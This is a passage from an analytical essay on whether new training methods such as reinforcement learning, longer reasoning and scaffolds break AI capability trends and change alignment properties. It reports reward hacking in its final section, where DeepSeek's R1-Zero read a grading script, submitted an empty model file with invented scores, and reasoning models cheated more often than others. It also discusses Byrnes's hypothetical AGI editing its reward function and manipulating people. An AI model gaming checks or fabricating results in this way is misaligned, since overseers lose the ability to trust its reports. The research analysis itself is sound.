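Byrnes answers the objection that someone would already have found such a profitable algorithm. He suggested that a problem might go unsolved for a long time and still turn out to have a simple solution. One of his examples was the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unsolved despite a $1 million prize. The first proof was not simple, although a shortened version appeared five days later. The example also now fits poorly with his prediction that language models would be only a helpful tool in the search for the new algorithm, like a search engine or a code library. If they can contribute crucial ideas to hard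 problems, they may help to find it sooner. Byrnes adds that he isn't sure he cares who finds it, because he is concerned with what happens afterwards.

He calls the result "brain-like AGI", meaning AI that uses the brain's algorithmic tricks, not a simulation of a brain. He classes it as actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. Such a system learns how its environment works and uses this knowledge to consider possible plans. A learned component called the critic estimates how good each plan is, and the system carries out the plans that score well. The critic learns from a reward signal produced by a function that the programmers write.

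*Foom & Doom 2* (2025) explains why Byrnes thinks such a system's motives would form differently. When a language model learns in pre-training that people write a certain word in a certain context, it tends, as a direct result, to write that word itself. Observing others doesn't change a person's behavior so directly. Someone who sees a man queuing for ice cream learns where to get it, but has no new reason to join the queue unless she already wants some. When people imitate each other, they do so because they want to, and Byrnes traces those wants back to the brain's reward signals.

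He thinks imitation explains almost all of what language models can do. In his illustration, which uses invented numbers, a model's chance of solving a hard mathematics problem is 10^−50 before training, 0.1% after pre-training, 1% after training on human or AI feedback, and 30% after RLVR. Measured in powers of ten, pre-training accounts for about 95% of the improvement. He accepts that the good behaviour of present models is usually genuine, because they pick up human-like habits through imitation. He worries more about RLVR because it rewards success by whatever means, and he expects his concerns to apply increasingly to language models if RLVR becomes a larger part of training.

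Brain-like AGI would have no imitation stage. Its motives would come from the reward function, and a system can satisfy a reward function as written without doing what its programmers intended. One game-playing program avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game forever. The critic can also misjudge a kind of plan it has never tried. Reward normally corrects the critic afterwards, but the correction comes too late if the plan was to edit the reward function itself. Byrnes predicts that by default such a system would treat people as a resource to manipulate. He thinks that a reward function that made kindness rewarding in itself could prevent this, but that nobody yet knows how to write one.

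Byrnes therefore replaces the evolution analogy with a story in which a designer called Ev builds humans 100,000 years ago. Ev gives them drives such as hunger and a liking for sweet things, tests them in Africa and then leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games and weight-loss drugs. She chose the drives herself, as AI programmers would, but their consequences still surprise her. Because the story contains no natural selection, Pope's reply about the genome doesn't apply to it. Byrnes acknowledges that the story is weak in another way, because Ev is away for 100,000 years, whereas developers can supervise and inspect their systems as they run.

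If Byrnes is right about brain-like AGI, the strong form of the objection gains a lot of support. The new models would lack the main source of good behaviour in present ones, so measuring that behaviour would tell us little about them. The conclusion weakens if developers add a new learning algorithm to a pre-trained language model, because the resulting system would keep at least part of what imitation provided. In the 2026 *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, the interviewer was struck by how capable and friendly Anthropic's coding agent had become, but Byrnes still expected the next kind of AI to be qualitatively different. The agent's friendliness does little to decide between his view and a more optimistic one, because we would expect it on either view from a system that learned mainly by imitating people.

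## Has a new mechanism already broken a capability trend?

Brain-like AGI is still hypothetical, so nobody can check whether it would break a capability trend, but reasoning models already exist. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, and its main competitors followed within months. Their arrival is a natural experiment, an event that researchers can study as if they had arranged it. If a new mechanism can break a capability trend, test scores from before and after 2024 should show it.

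### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

The main evidence comes from Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, followed four measures over time:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score
- the 50% time horizon of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which expresses ability as the length of software task a model can complete half the time
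- an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index of results on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems

Epoch AI put different mathematics tests on one scale by estimating an ability θ for each model and a difficulty b for each question. It modeled the chance of a correct answer as σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

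Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, y is the score and t is the number of years since the first data point.

| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | constant |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, one for the rest | constant within each group |
| Line with at most one bend | chosen automatically | changes once or never |
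| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) | rises slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | rises steadily |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | rises |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | rises in proportion to itself |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at time t₀ |

A flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly, so Epoch AI compared the curves by their forecasts. It used expanding-window cross-validation, fitting each curve to the early data, measuring how far the curve's predictions for the next six months were from the actual scores, then adding one more observation and repeating. Epoch AI also checked whether leaving out single observations changed which curve came out best, and tried four ways of choosing which models to include.

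The reasoning split gave the best forecasts on ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. But several of the smoothly accelerating curves forecast individual measures nearly as well, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence that it did so at one moment.

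In a later update, Epoch AI estimated that the ECI frontier had grown 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The best non-reasoning score rose 11 points in two years, from 126.2 (GPT-4, March 2023) to 137.6 (GPT-4.5, February 2025). The best reasoning score rose 26 points in 21 months, from 136.6 (o1-mini) to 162.5 (Claude Fable 5, June 2026).

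A single line fitted the WeirdML scores best, with no break in the trend. The benchmark's rules may explain this, since models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on. Epoch AI may also have missed a break, because it had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, too little to detect a moderate change reliably.

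A more basic objection applies to all such curves. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal intervals, unlike the Celsius scale, on which every degree is the same size. A benchmark may rank two models correctly without showing how much better one of them is. If so, a bend in the curve could come from the benchmark's scale rather than from a change in how fast models are improving.

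Rankings alone still provide some evidence, because they don't depend on how much one point is worth. OpenAI called GPT-4.5 its largest model at release, yet GPT-4.5 scored only one point above o1-mini, a small reasoning model from five months earlier, and their uncertainty ranges overlap.

### When the time-horizon trend changed

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. Human experts first attempt each task, and METR uses their times to set the task's length. METR then gives an AI agent the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate at each length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to the time human experts need, and agents usually finish much sooner.

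METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and perhaps faster since 2024. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's more recent estimate of the doubling time after 2023, which is about 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158. Over two years, the horizon would grow about 11-fold with a seven-month doubling time and about 50-fold with a 129-day one.

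The doubling time is fairly stable under other assumptions. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the time horizons were much less certain.

A bigger worry is that difficulty may not rise evenly along the time scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AIs barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models were crossing this flat stretch in 2023 and 2024, which may have exaggerated their speed-up.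 The flat stretch can't explain why horizons kept growing fast once they reached several hours.

The timing of the change is evidence against crediting it to reasoning models. One independent analyst fitted a line with a single bend to METR's record-setting models and found that the faster trend began in February or March 2024, about half a year before o1-preview. Several models without long reasoning were already on the faster line. The analyst also refitted the line thousands of times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the data. The median estimate for the bend was late April 2024, and 95% of the estimates fell before mid-May, with a few as early as the start of 2023.

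The analyst later fitted one line to models with long reasoning and another to those without, and included models that had not set records. This time the result looked like good evidence that long reasoning was responsible. Fitting a single trend that bends at one date means assuming that every model changed then, whereas fitting separate lines allows for old and new kinds of model being released during the same period.

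The new training mechanism may also have been in use before long visible reasoning appeared and before the term "reasoning model" existed. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 as an ordinary model, but it was unusually good at software engineering. Some observers suspected that Anthropic had already trained it by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

### Several changes at once

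Epoch AI calls the split between reasoning and non-reasoning models an imperfect dichotomy because several changes arrived within a few months. Developers used more reinforcement learning after pre-training, their models began to write out reasoning, and developers used more computation to run them. The scores cannot separate the effects of these changes. This matters less for the objection to model-size sweeps than for a theory of reasoning, because none of the three changes requires a larger model.

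Growth in training compute is a less likely cause. *METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, notes that compute had historically grown three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as time horizons did before 2024. Horizons then began to grow tenfold a year without a matching acceleration in compute. The post attributes the faster growth to scaled-up reinforcement learning and predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training uses a large share of the compute budget.

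In November 2026, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR thought AI's contribution to AI research probably accounted for most of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this explanation. If it is correct, developers are finding improvements faster, and this is a second cause, unrelated to model size, that now affects the trend.

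All three measures that sped up mainly cover programming and mathematics, the fields best suited to RLVR. Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have accelerated. METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

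Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found a similar gap in everyday work by comparing horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The break after 2024 is real for checkable tasks, but it may be much smaller for the other things people want AI to do.

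### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it held back from general release partly because of its hacking abilities. Until Mythos, Anthropic's models had followed a fairly straight line on the company's own version of ECI, which adds internal benchmarks. If the line bends at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, making it 1.86 times as steep. If it bends at Opus 4.6, the slope rises from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.28 times as steep. The larger figure depends on the rise between two models announced two months apart.

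METR's measurement pointed to a smaller change. It estimated the 50% horizon of an early version of Mythos at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR's corrected estimate for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, was about 12 hours. At METR's 129-day doubling time, that would grow to almost 17 hours in 61 days. Before METR's result, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) had predicted 16 hours from a fit to 14 reasoning-era models.

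By contrast, *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, by abstatisticalconsulting, uses Anthropic's index to estimate a time horizon of about 34 hours for the launch version. This would require horizons to double every 41 days, three times as fast as the trend.

METR's interval contains both 17 and 34 hours, so it is consistent with both readings. On the day it published the Mythos result, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR had too few long tasks to identify the longest ones a model could complete.

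The two indices also have different comparison groups. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that outside estimates put Mythos on trend after converting its score to Epoch AI's public scale, which includes OpenAI's and Google's models. Todd notes that Anthropic had been behind on that index and may have caught up. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 later in April, close to the outside estimate of about 161 for Mythos, which is consistent with this explanation. If so, Mythos was a much bigger jump for Anthropic than for the field.

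Even a real jump might not be due to a new mechanism. Todd thinks chance or an unusually large training run is the most plausible explanation, partly because Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times larger. A commenter on *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* likewise said people should expect a step up in size and pre-training compute to be off trend. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and did not publish the details. So outsiders don't know whether Mythos is an example of scaling or of a new method.

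### The wave of solved mathematical problems

The most striking recent change is in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four.

AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* gives an older base rate. Notable conjectures on Wikipedia appeared to have a half-life of about 100 years, though the sample has several biases. At that rate, about one problem in 300 is solved every six months, or an average of 0.35 from a list of 100. The two lists differ, and the most-discussed problems may not be typical, but no plausible correction would bring 32 close to 0.35.

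The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* dates the wave from May 2026, when OpenAI published a counterexample to a geometric conjecture open since 1946. In August, OpenAI presented solutions to ten more open problems. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's estimate that finding them took about $2,000 of computation in total.

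*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems in the large October release, with 63% fully solved and special cases solved for another 27%. OpenAI had tried about 4,000. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, very roughly $100 to $1,000, which rules out thousands of agents working on each problem. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which brute force might be enough to find. djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

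The cause is unclear because the companies have not disclosed how large these models are, how they trained them or what changed between versions. Leech and colleagues add that OpenAI released its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. One important result, which narrowed the region where the Riemann hypothesis could fail, did not come from the standard procedure. In August, Mowshowitz did not know how much better OpenAI's new model was at mathematics than its predecessors.

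Steady gains in ability can produce a long period with almost no solved problems, followed by a sudden wave. If 100 open problems all have the same difficulty, and a model's chance of solving each one follows Epoch AI's formula with a = 1, then a model whose ability is 8 units below that difficulty will solve about 0.03 of the problems on average. As ability rises in steps of 2 units, the expected number of solved problems goes to 0.2, then 2, then 12, then 50.

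Real problems vary in difficulty, which would spread out the wave, and companies also began attempting thousands of problems at once. The count is therefore weak evidence for a new mechanism in 2026, but much better evidence that a smooth trend can have abrupt consequences.

### Forecasts from before the change

A size trend from before 2024 would have made poor predictions. Epoch AI's table includes a size sweep, the Llama 2 models that Meta released in July 2023. They scored 98.4 at 7B parameters, 105.6 at 13B, 104.6 at 34B and 113.6 at 70B. A straight line fitted to these scores against the logarithm of size rises by about 12.6 points for each tenfold increase in size and predicts about 124 at 671B parameters.

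DeepSeek released two models of that size around the start of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model, scored 133.1. R1, a reasoning model trained from the same base, scored 139.7. The line was too low by 9 points for V3 and by 15 for R1. On that line, a Llama 2 model would have needed about 11 trillion parameters to match R1. The slope is uncertain because it rests on four noisy scores. V3 and R1 use a small part of their parameters for each token, and counting only those parameters would make the line's error larger.

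More than half of the trend's error was already present in V3, before long reasoning was added. V3 had more training data than Llama 2, a different architecture and many smaller improvements. So a size trend can fail because of ordinary changes in how models are built and trained, and a new mechanism adds to the error.

Forecasters can avoid part of this problem by fitting scores against time, which automatically includes ordinary improvements. The resulting forecast is still too low. If the frontier had risen from GPT-4's score at 6 points a year, it would have reached about 146 by June 2026, and it actually reached 162.5. Even the 6-point slope is generous, because it uses models released as late as 2025. The 2023 data alone are too sparse to fit a slope to the ECI frontier, because GPT-4 held the record until Claude 3 Opus passed it by 0.3 points in February 2024.

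An old trend can mislead forecasters even after a change in it has become visible. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast Cotra made in January 2026 that the 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she had raised her forecast to allow for a possible acceleration. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, then corrected this in early March to about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66. Even with the lower estimate, Cotra now expected more than 100 hours by December.

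This record supports the objection's premise that a new mechanism can make capability depart from an earlier trend, though it supports the weak form better than the strong one. The old trends correctly predicted the direction of progress but not its speed. Forecasters could fit a new trend once a few reasoning models existed, but not in 2023, when there were none.

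## How much capability can be added without a larger model?

Developers can improve a model's performance without adding parameters by giving it longer to reason or by building a better scaffold around it. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen et al., 2026) uses the term "test-time scaling" for gains that come from extra computation and leave the model unchanged afterwards.

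### Early estimates of the gains

Developers were adding capability this way before reasoning models existed. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues used their compute-equivalent gain measure to assess fourteen such techniques. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute on the relevant benchmarks, and some more than a twentyfold increase.

Tool use was one of the clearest cases of adding capability without a larger model. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and several other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took about 0.1% of its pre-training compute.

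Search brought similar gains but took much more compute to run. A method called LATS repeatedly asks the model for five possible next steps, has the model review each one, and explores the most promising further, up to eight steps deep. That makes 5 × 8 × 2 = 80 calls to the model instead of one. GPT-3.5 with LATS outperformed GPT-4 with ordinary prompting on a set of programming problems, though GPT-4 had taken roughly ten times as much compute to train.

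Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other researchers' papers and don't have high confidence in any single estimate. But the techniques were cheap, with fine-tuning usually costing less than 1% as much as the original training, so people who couldn't afford to train such a model could still improve one.

### Longer reasoning

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Toby Ord tried to work out how much of a reasoning model's improvement comes from reinforcement learning and how much from its longer chains of thought. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed Anthropic had started from.

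Ord plotted the reasoning model's benchmark scores against the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote. The scores lay close to a straight line, and the older model's score was slightly below it. The vertical distance from the older model's score to the line is the gain from reinforcement learning at a fixed reasoning length. The rest of the improvement comes from reasoning for up to about 30 times longer.

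| Benchmark | Gain at fixed length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Two researchers at Epoch AI had earlier credited about half of the gain to reinforcement learning and half to longer reasoning. They measured the effect of reinforcement learning with the reasoning model's thinking switched off. Even then, the model wrote about twice as much reasoning in its answers as the older model, so part of the gain they credited to reinforcement learning came from longer reasoning.

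Ord's figures cover one pair of models from one company. Reinforcement learning taught the model to use such long reasoning productively, so the figures don't mean that developers could have had most of the gain without that training.

At first, reinforcement learning added capability with little extra compute. Suppose pre-training uses 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning uses 1. Ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total from 101 to 110, and a hundred times as much raises it to 200. The next tenfold increase raises it to 1,100. In July 2025, xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 suggested that the company had already used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, so further increases would add substantially to the total. Longer reasoning differs in that the developer must supply the extra compute every time someone uses the model.

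Returns to longer reasoning also diminish. A straight line on a logarithmic axis means each equal gain in score requires multiplying the number of tokens by the same factor. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* adds that brute-force methods, such as generating a huge number of answers, produce similar lines, so the line alone doesn't show that long reasoning is more efficient than brute force.

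Ord's conclusion about recent progress is disputed. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that a model may use more tokens because it is doing a larger task. The post counts a gain as inference scaling only if it comes from spending more relative to the cost of having a person do the same task, and its author doubts that most gains in 2025 meet this definition. This is compatible with Ord's measurements, which cover the initial step from an ordinary model to a reasoning model.

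### Many attempts and a checker

If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt succeeds 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20 = 88%. Another 20 attempts would raise this to 98.5%, adding only 11 points for the same amount of compute.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that a checker always recognizes a correct answer. The attempts often aren't independent, because the model can't solve some tasks however often it tries. If it can never solve half the tasks and solves the other half 20% of the time, its average success rate is still 10%, but 20 attempts succeed on only 49% of tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded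 or all failed, compared with about 60% expected from independent runs.

A weak checker reduces the gain from repeated attempts even more. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 10% of the wrong ones, and the user takes the first answer it accepts. Each attempt then has a 10% chance of producing an accepted correct answer and a 9% chance of producing an accepted wrong one. With 20 attempts, the user gets a correct answer 52% of the time, and more attempts cannot raise this above 10/19, or 53%. If the checker accepts only 1% of wrong answers, the limit is 92%.

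McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), mainly at the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured the effect of feedback in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They let six OpenAI and Anthropic models submit answers repeatedly, and in one condition told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, resubmitting added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. Even the 9 points are generous, because the researchers counted a task as solved if any submission was correct. When they scored only the first or last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks.

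The same study also compared a typical published token budget with a much larger one, then split the larger budget among ten independent runs. These are the average gains on the four benchmarks that score tasks as pass or fail:

| Benchmark | Typical and larger budget (tokens) | Gain from larger budget (points) | Further gain from ten runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 and 5 million | 11.9 | 18.9 |
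| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million and 10 million | 11.7 | 2.8 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million and 10 million | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million and 30 million | 0.3 | 2.8 |

The last column counts a success if any of the ten runs succeeds, so it also assumes a perfect checker. The FrontierMath figures are uncertain because they come from only 12 problems. On that benchmark, the three newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run.

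The small gains in software reflect token budgets that were already large. The Decoder's *UK AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that success on software tasks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens, and that models solved about 8% of cybersecurity tasks only with more than 10 million. In AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, no model could complete the task with fewer than 30 million tokens.

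Larger token limits don't always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that ran out of tokens on about 81% of the cybersecurity tasks it failed. Doubling its limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens made almost no difference, apparently because the model was using its tokens unproductively.

### Long tasks and error correction

A single mistake can ruin a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task 37% of the time (0.99^100). A scaffold that catches and repairs half of the errors would raise this to 61% (0.995^100), and one that catches and repairs nine in ten would raise it to 90% (0.999^100).

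This arithmetic assumes that every step must succeed, the chance of an error is the same at every step, and the scaffold never damages a correct step. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), also by Ord, applied the same idea to METR's data and proposed that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a task would take a human. According to Zhao, Ord concluded in 2026 that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on.

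Zhao shows that METR's curves can't settle this because a mix of easier and harder tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. In the 100-step example, if the error rate per step is zero on half the tasks and 2% on the other half, the average is still 1%, but the agent completes 57% of the tasks instead of 37%.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) shows how much error correction can add to a small model under favourable conditions. The researchers' system solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves, and made every move correctly. It gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does no long reasoning. It discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and collected more answers for each move until one led every other by three votes.

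If a correct answer has probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, voting until one answer leads by k chooses correctly with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p at 99% and a lead of three, the error rate is about one per million steps, and the 100-step task succeeds 99.99% of the time. This takes at least three calls per step.

The puzzle suited this method unusually well. It divides into known steps, every prompt included the strategy, and the model rarely repeated its errors. In two test runs on 10,000 sampled moves, the model got no move wrong both times. Few real jobs come with a complete list of steps, and voting doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake each time.

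### One model in different scaffolds

Measurements of how much a scaffold affects a model's score disagree widely. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% on software tasks depending on its scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5, however, scored 76.8% in a scaffold of about 100 lines of code and 77.6% in a far more elaborate one. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), which uses "harness" to mean scaffold, reports much larger gaps for recent models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a specialized coding scaffold and 34% in a general-purpose one, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, respectively.

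In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models in three widely used coding scaffolds, Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. They also reran the same model in the same scaffold, a control that earlier comparisons lacked. No scaffold was best for every model. Most differences that they could measure precisely were within 5 points, and changing the scaffold altered about as many task results as a rerun did.

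There were exceptions. OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other scaffolds with one model but 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent with another. Token use varied more than success rates. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found up to a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task.

Poor connections between scaffold and benchmark may explain some of the larger gaps. Liu and Han cite a scaffold whose score rose from 19% to 73% once researchers had connected it fully to the test. Their own result is also narrow, since all three of their scaffolds let the model run commands and edit files. A scaffold matters more when it provides something the model would otherwise lack, such as memory. Liu and Han cite a package that manages what stays in the context window and nearly doubled a small model's score when the window held only 20,000 tokens.

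### Teams of agents

Developers can also divide a task among several copies of a model. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, giving each the same tools, prompts and compute. Relative to a single agent, team performance ranged from 81% better on financial analysis, which splits naturally into parts, to 70% worse on planning tasks, in which each step depends on the last. Teams tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

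Some apparent gains from teamwork come from making more attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies and reanalysed one in which five agents debated their answers. A single agent averaged 67.0% and the debate 71.5%, but a majority vote among five separate answers scored 74.7%. Across the audit, teams beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, and in 53 of those the advantage disappeared when the single agent also had repeated attempts.

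Leading models still differ in how well they delegate. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) asked agents to build a server for running a language model and scored each server by its income. When the researchers required agents to use helpers, income per GPU-hour (an hour's use of one AI chip) rose from $7.31 to $10.32 for Claude Opus 5.5's server but fell from $9.70 to $2.09 for GPT-6.1 Sol's. GPT-6.1 Sol gave its 18 helpers separate small parts to improve, and they patched the sample server instead of redesigning it.

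### What a sweep at one setting misses

A sweep usually runs every model at one reasoning budget r₀ and in one scaffold s₀, so it fits the curve P(N, m₀, r₀, s₀), which leaves out other budgets and scaffolds as well as other mechanisms. This error can grow over time, because McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets by solving harder tasks, and a test with a small fixed budget would miss part of that improvement.

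An alignment property can change for the same reason. Suppose a model solves a task properly in 10% of attempts and hacks its reward in 1%, and a flawed checker accepts both. In a sweep with one attempt per task, the rate of reward hacking is 1%. If a user lets the model try 20 times and takes the first accepted answer, about 8% of tasks end in a hack. The rate rises without any change to the model, because the user keeps only answers that the checker accepts.

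Researchers can add these settings to a sweep without training any new models. The invented laboratory from earlier sections ran models of five sizes on 10,000 tasks each, or 50,000 runs in total. Testing every size with four reasoning budgets and three scaffolds would make 60 combinations, and 1,000 tasks for each would take 60,000 runs. The long runs would cost more, and the estimate for each combination would be less precise because it would use fewer tasks.

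Some of the extra data takes little extra effort to collect. McFadyen and colleagues recorded when each run first reached a correct answer, so they could use one long run to work out what the model would have achieved with any smaller budget. They then reanalysed the same runs to compare one long attempt with several short ones. Testing the settings in combination is still important, because Liu and Han found that a scaffold that helps one model can hurt another.

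Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer to allow for scaffolds not yet built, with precautions starting while a model is still somewhat below the capability level that developers consider dangerous. Varying reinforcement learning takes more compute than varying a scaffold, because each version needs its own training run.

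## Do alignment properties change when the mechanism changes and the size does not?

Reinforcement learning is expensive to repeat, but some developers have released models that share a base and differ only in their later training. Researchers can compare these models, or let one finished model reason for longer. Both methods keep the number of parameters fixed, so any change in an alignment property must come from something else. This is the most direct test of the objection's premise that such a property can depend on the mechanism as well as on size.

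### Two models from one base

DeepSeek built V3 and R1-Zero on the same 671B architecture with the same pre-training. It post-trained V3 mainly by supervised fine-tuning, but trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often each model cheats.

The benchmark gives a model a sandboxed computer, a task description, and tools for running commands and editing files. The four kinds of task are building a data pipeline, finding a fault in server logs, speeding up a program, and reconstructing a dataset from fragments. The prompt does not mention monitoring or tests. Software logs every command and file access, and fixed rules determine whether the model exploited a weakness in the setup. In one run, R1-Zero had to train a predictive model and report its accuracy. It read the script that checks submissions,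 saw that the script never loaded the trained model, and submitted an empty model file with plausible invented scores.

V3 exploited a weakness in 0.6% of runs (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%), and R1-Zero did so in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). In the earlier notation, the difference estimates P(N, m₁) − P(N, m₀) at a single N.

Thaman acknowledges that the comparison is not a "single-variable ablation", an experiment that changes only one thing. R1-Zero received reinforcement learning but not the fine-tuning that V3 received. If fine-tuning on good answers suppresses cheating, its absence explains part of the gap. DeepSeek's R1, which had both kinds of training, might have helped to separate the two causes, but it was not among the 13 models tested.

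The samples are also small. The width of the intervals implies about 275 runs per model, so V3's rate reflects roughly two exploits. Thaman reports separate V3 rates of 0.4% to 0.8% for the four kinds of task. With about 70 runs of each kind, a single exploit would give a rate of 1.4%, so those figures do not fit the sample size the paper describes. The overall gap is large enough to hold despite this problem.

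OpenAI's models differ in the same direction. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, exploited weaknesses in 0.9% of runs. The reasoning models all did so more often: o1 in 6.8%, o3-mini in 7.1%, o4-mini in 8.4% and o3 in 11.8%. OpenAI has not published the models' sizes, so this comparison does not control for size. The mini models are presumably smaller than o1 and still exploited weaknesses slightly more often, although differences that small could be due to chance.

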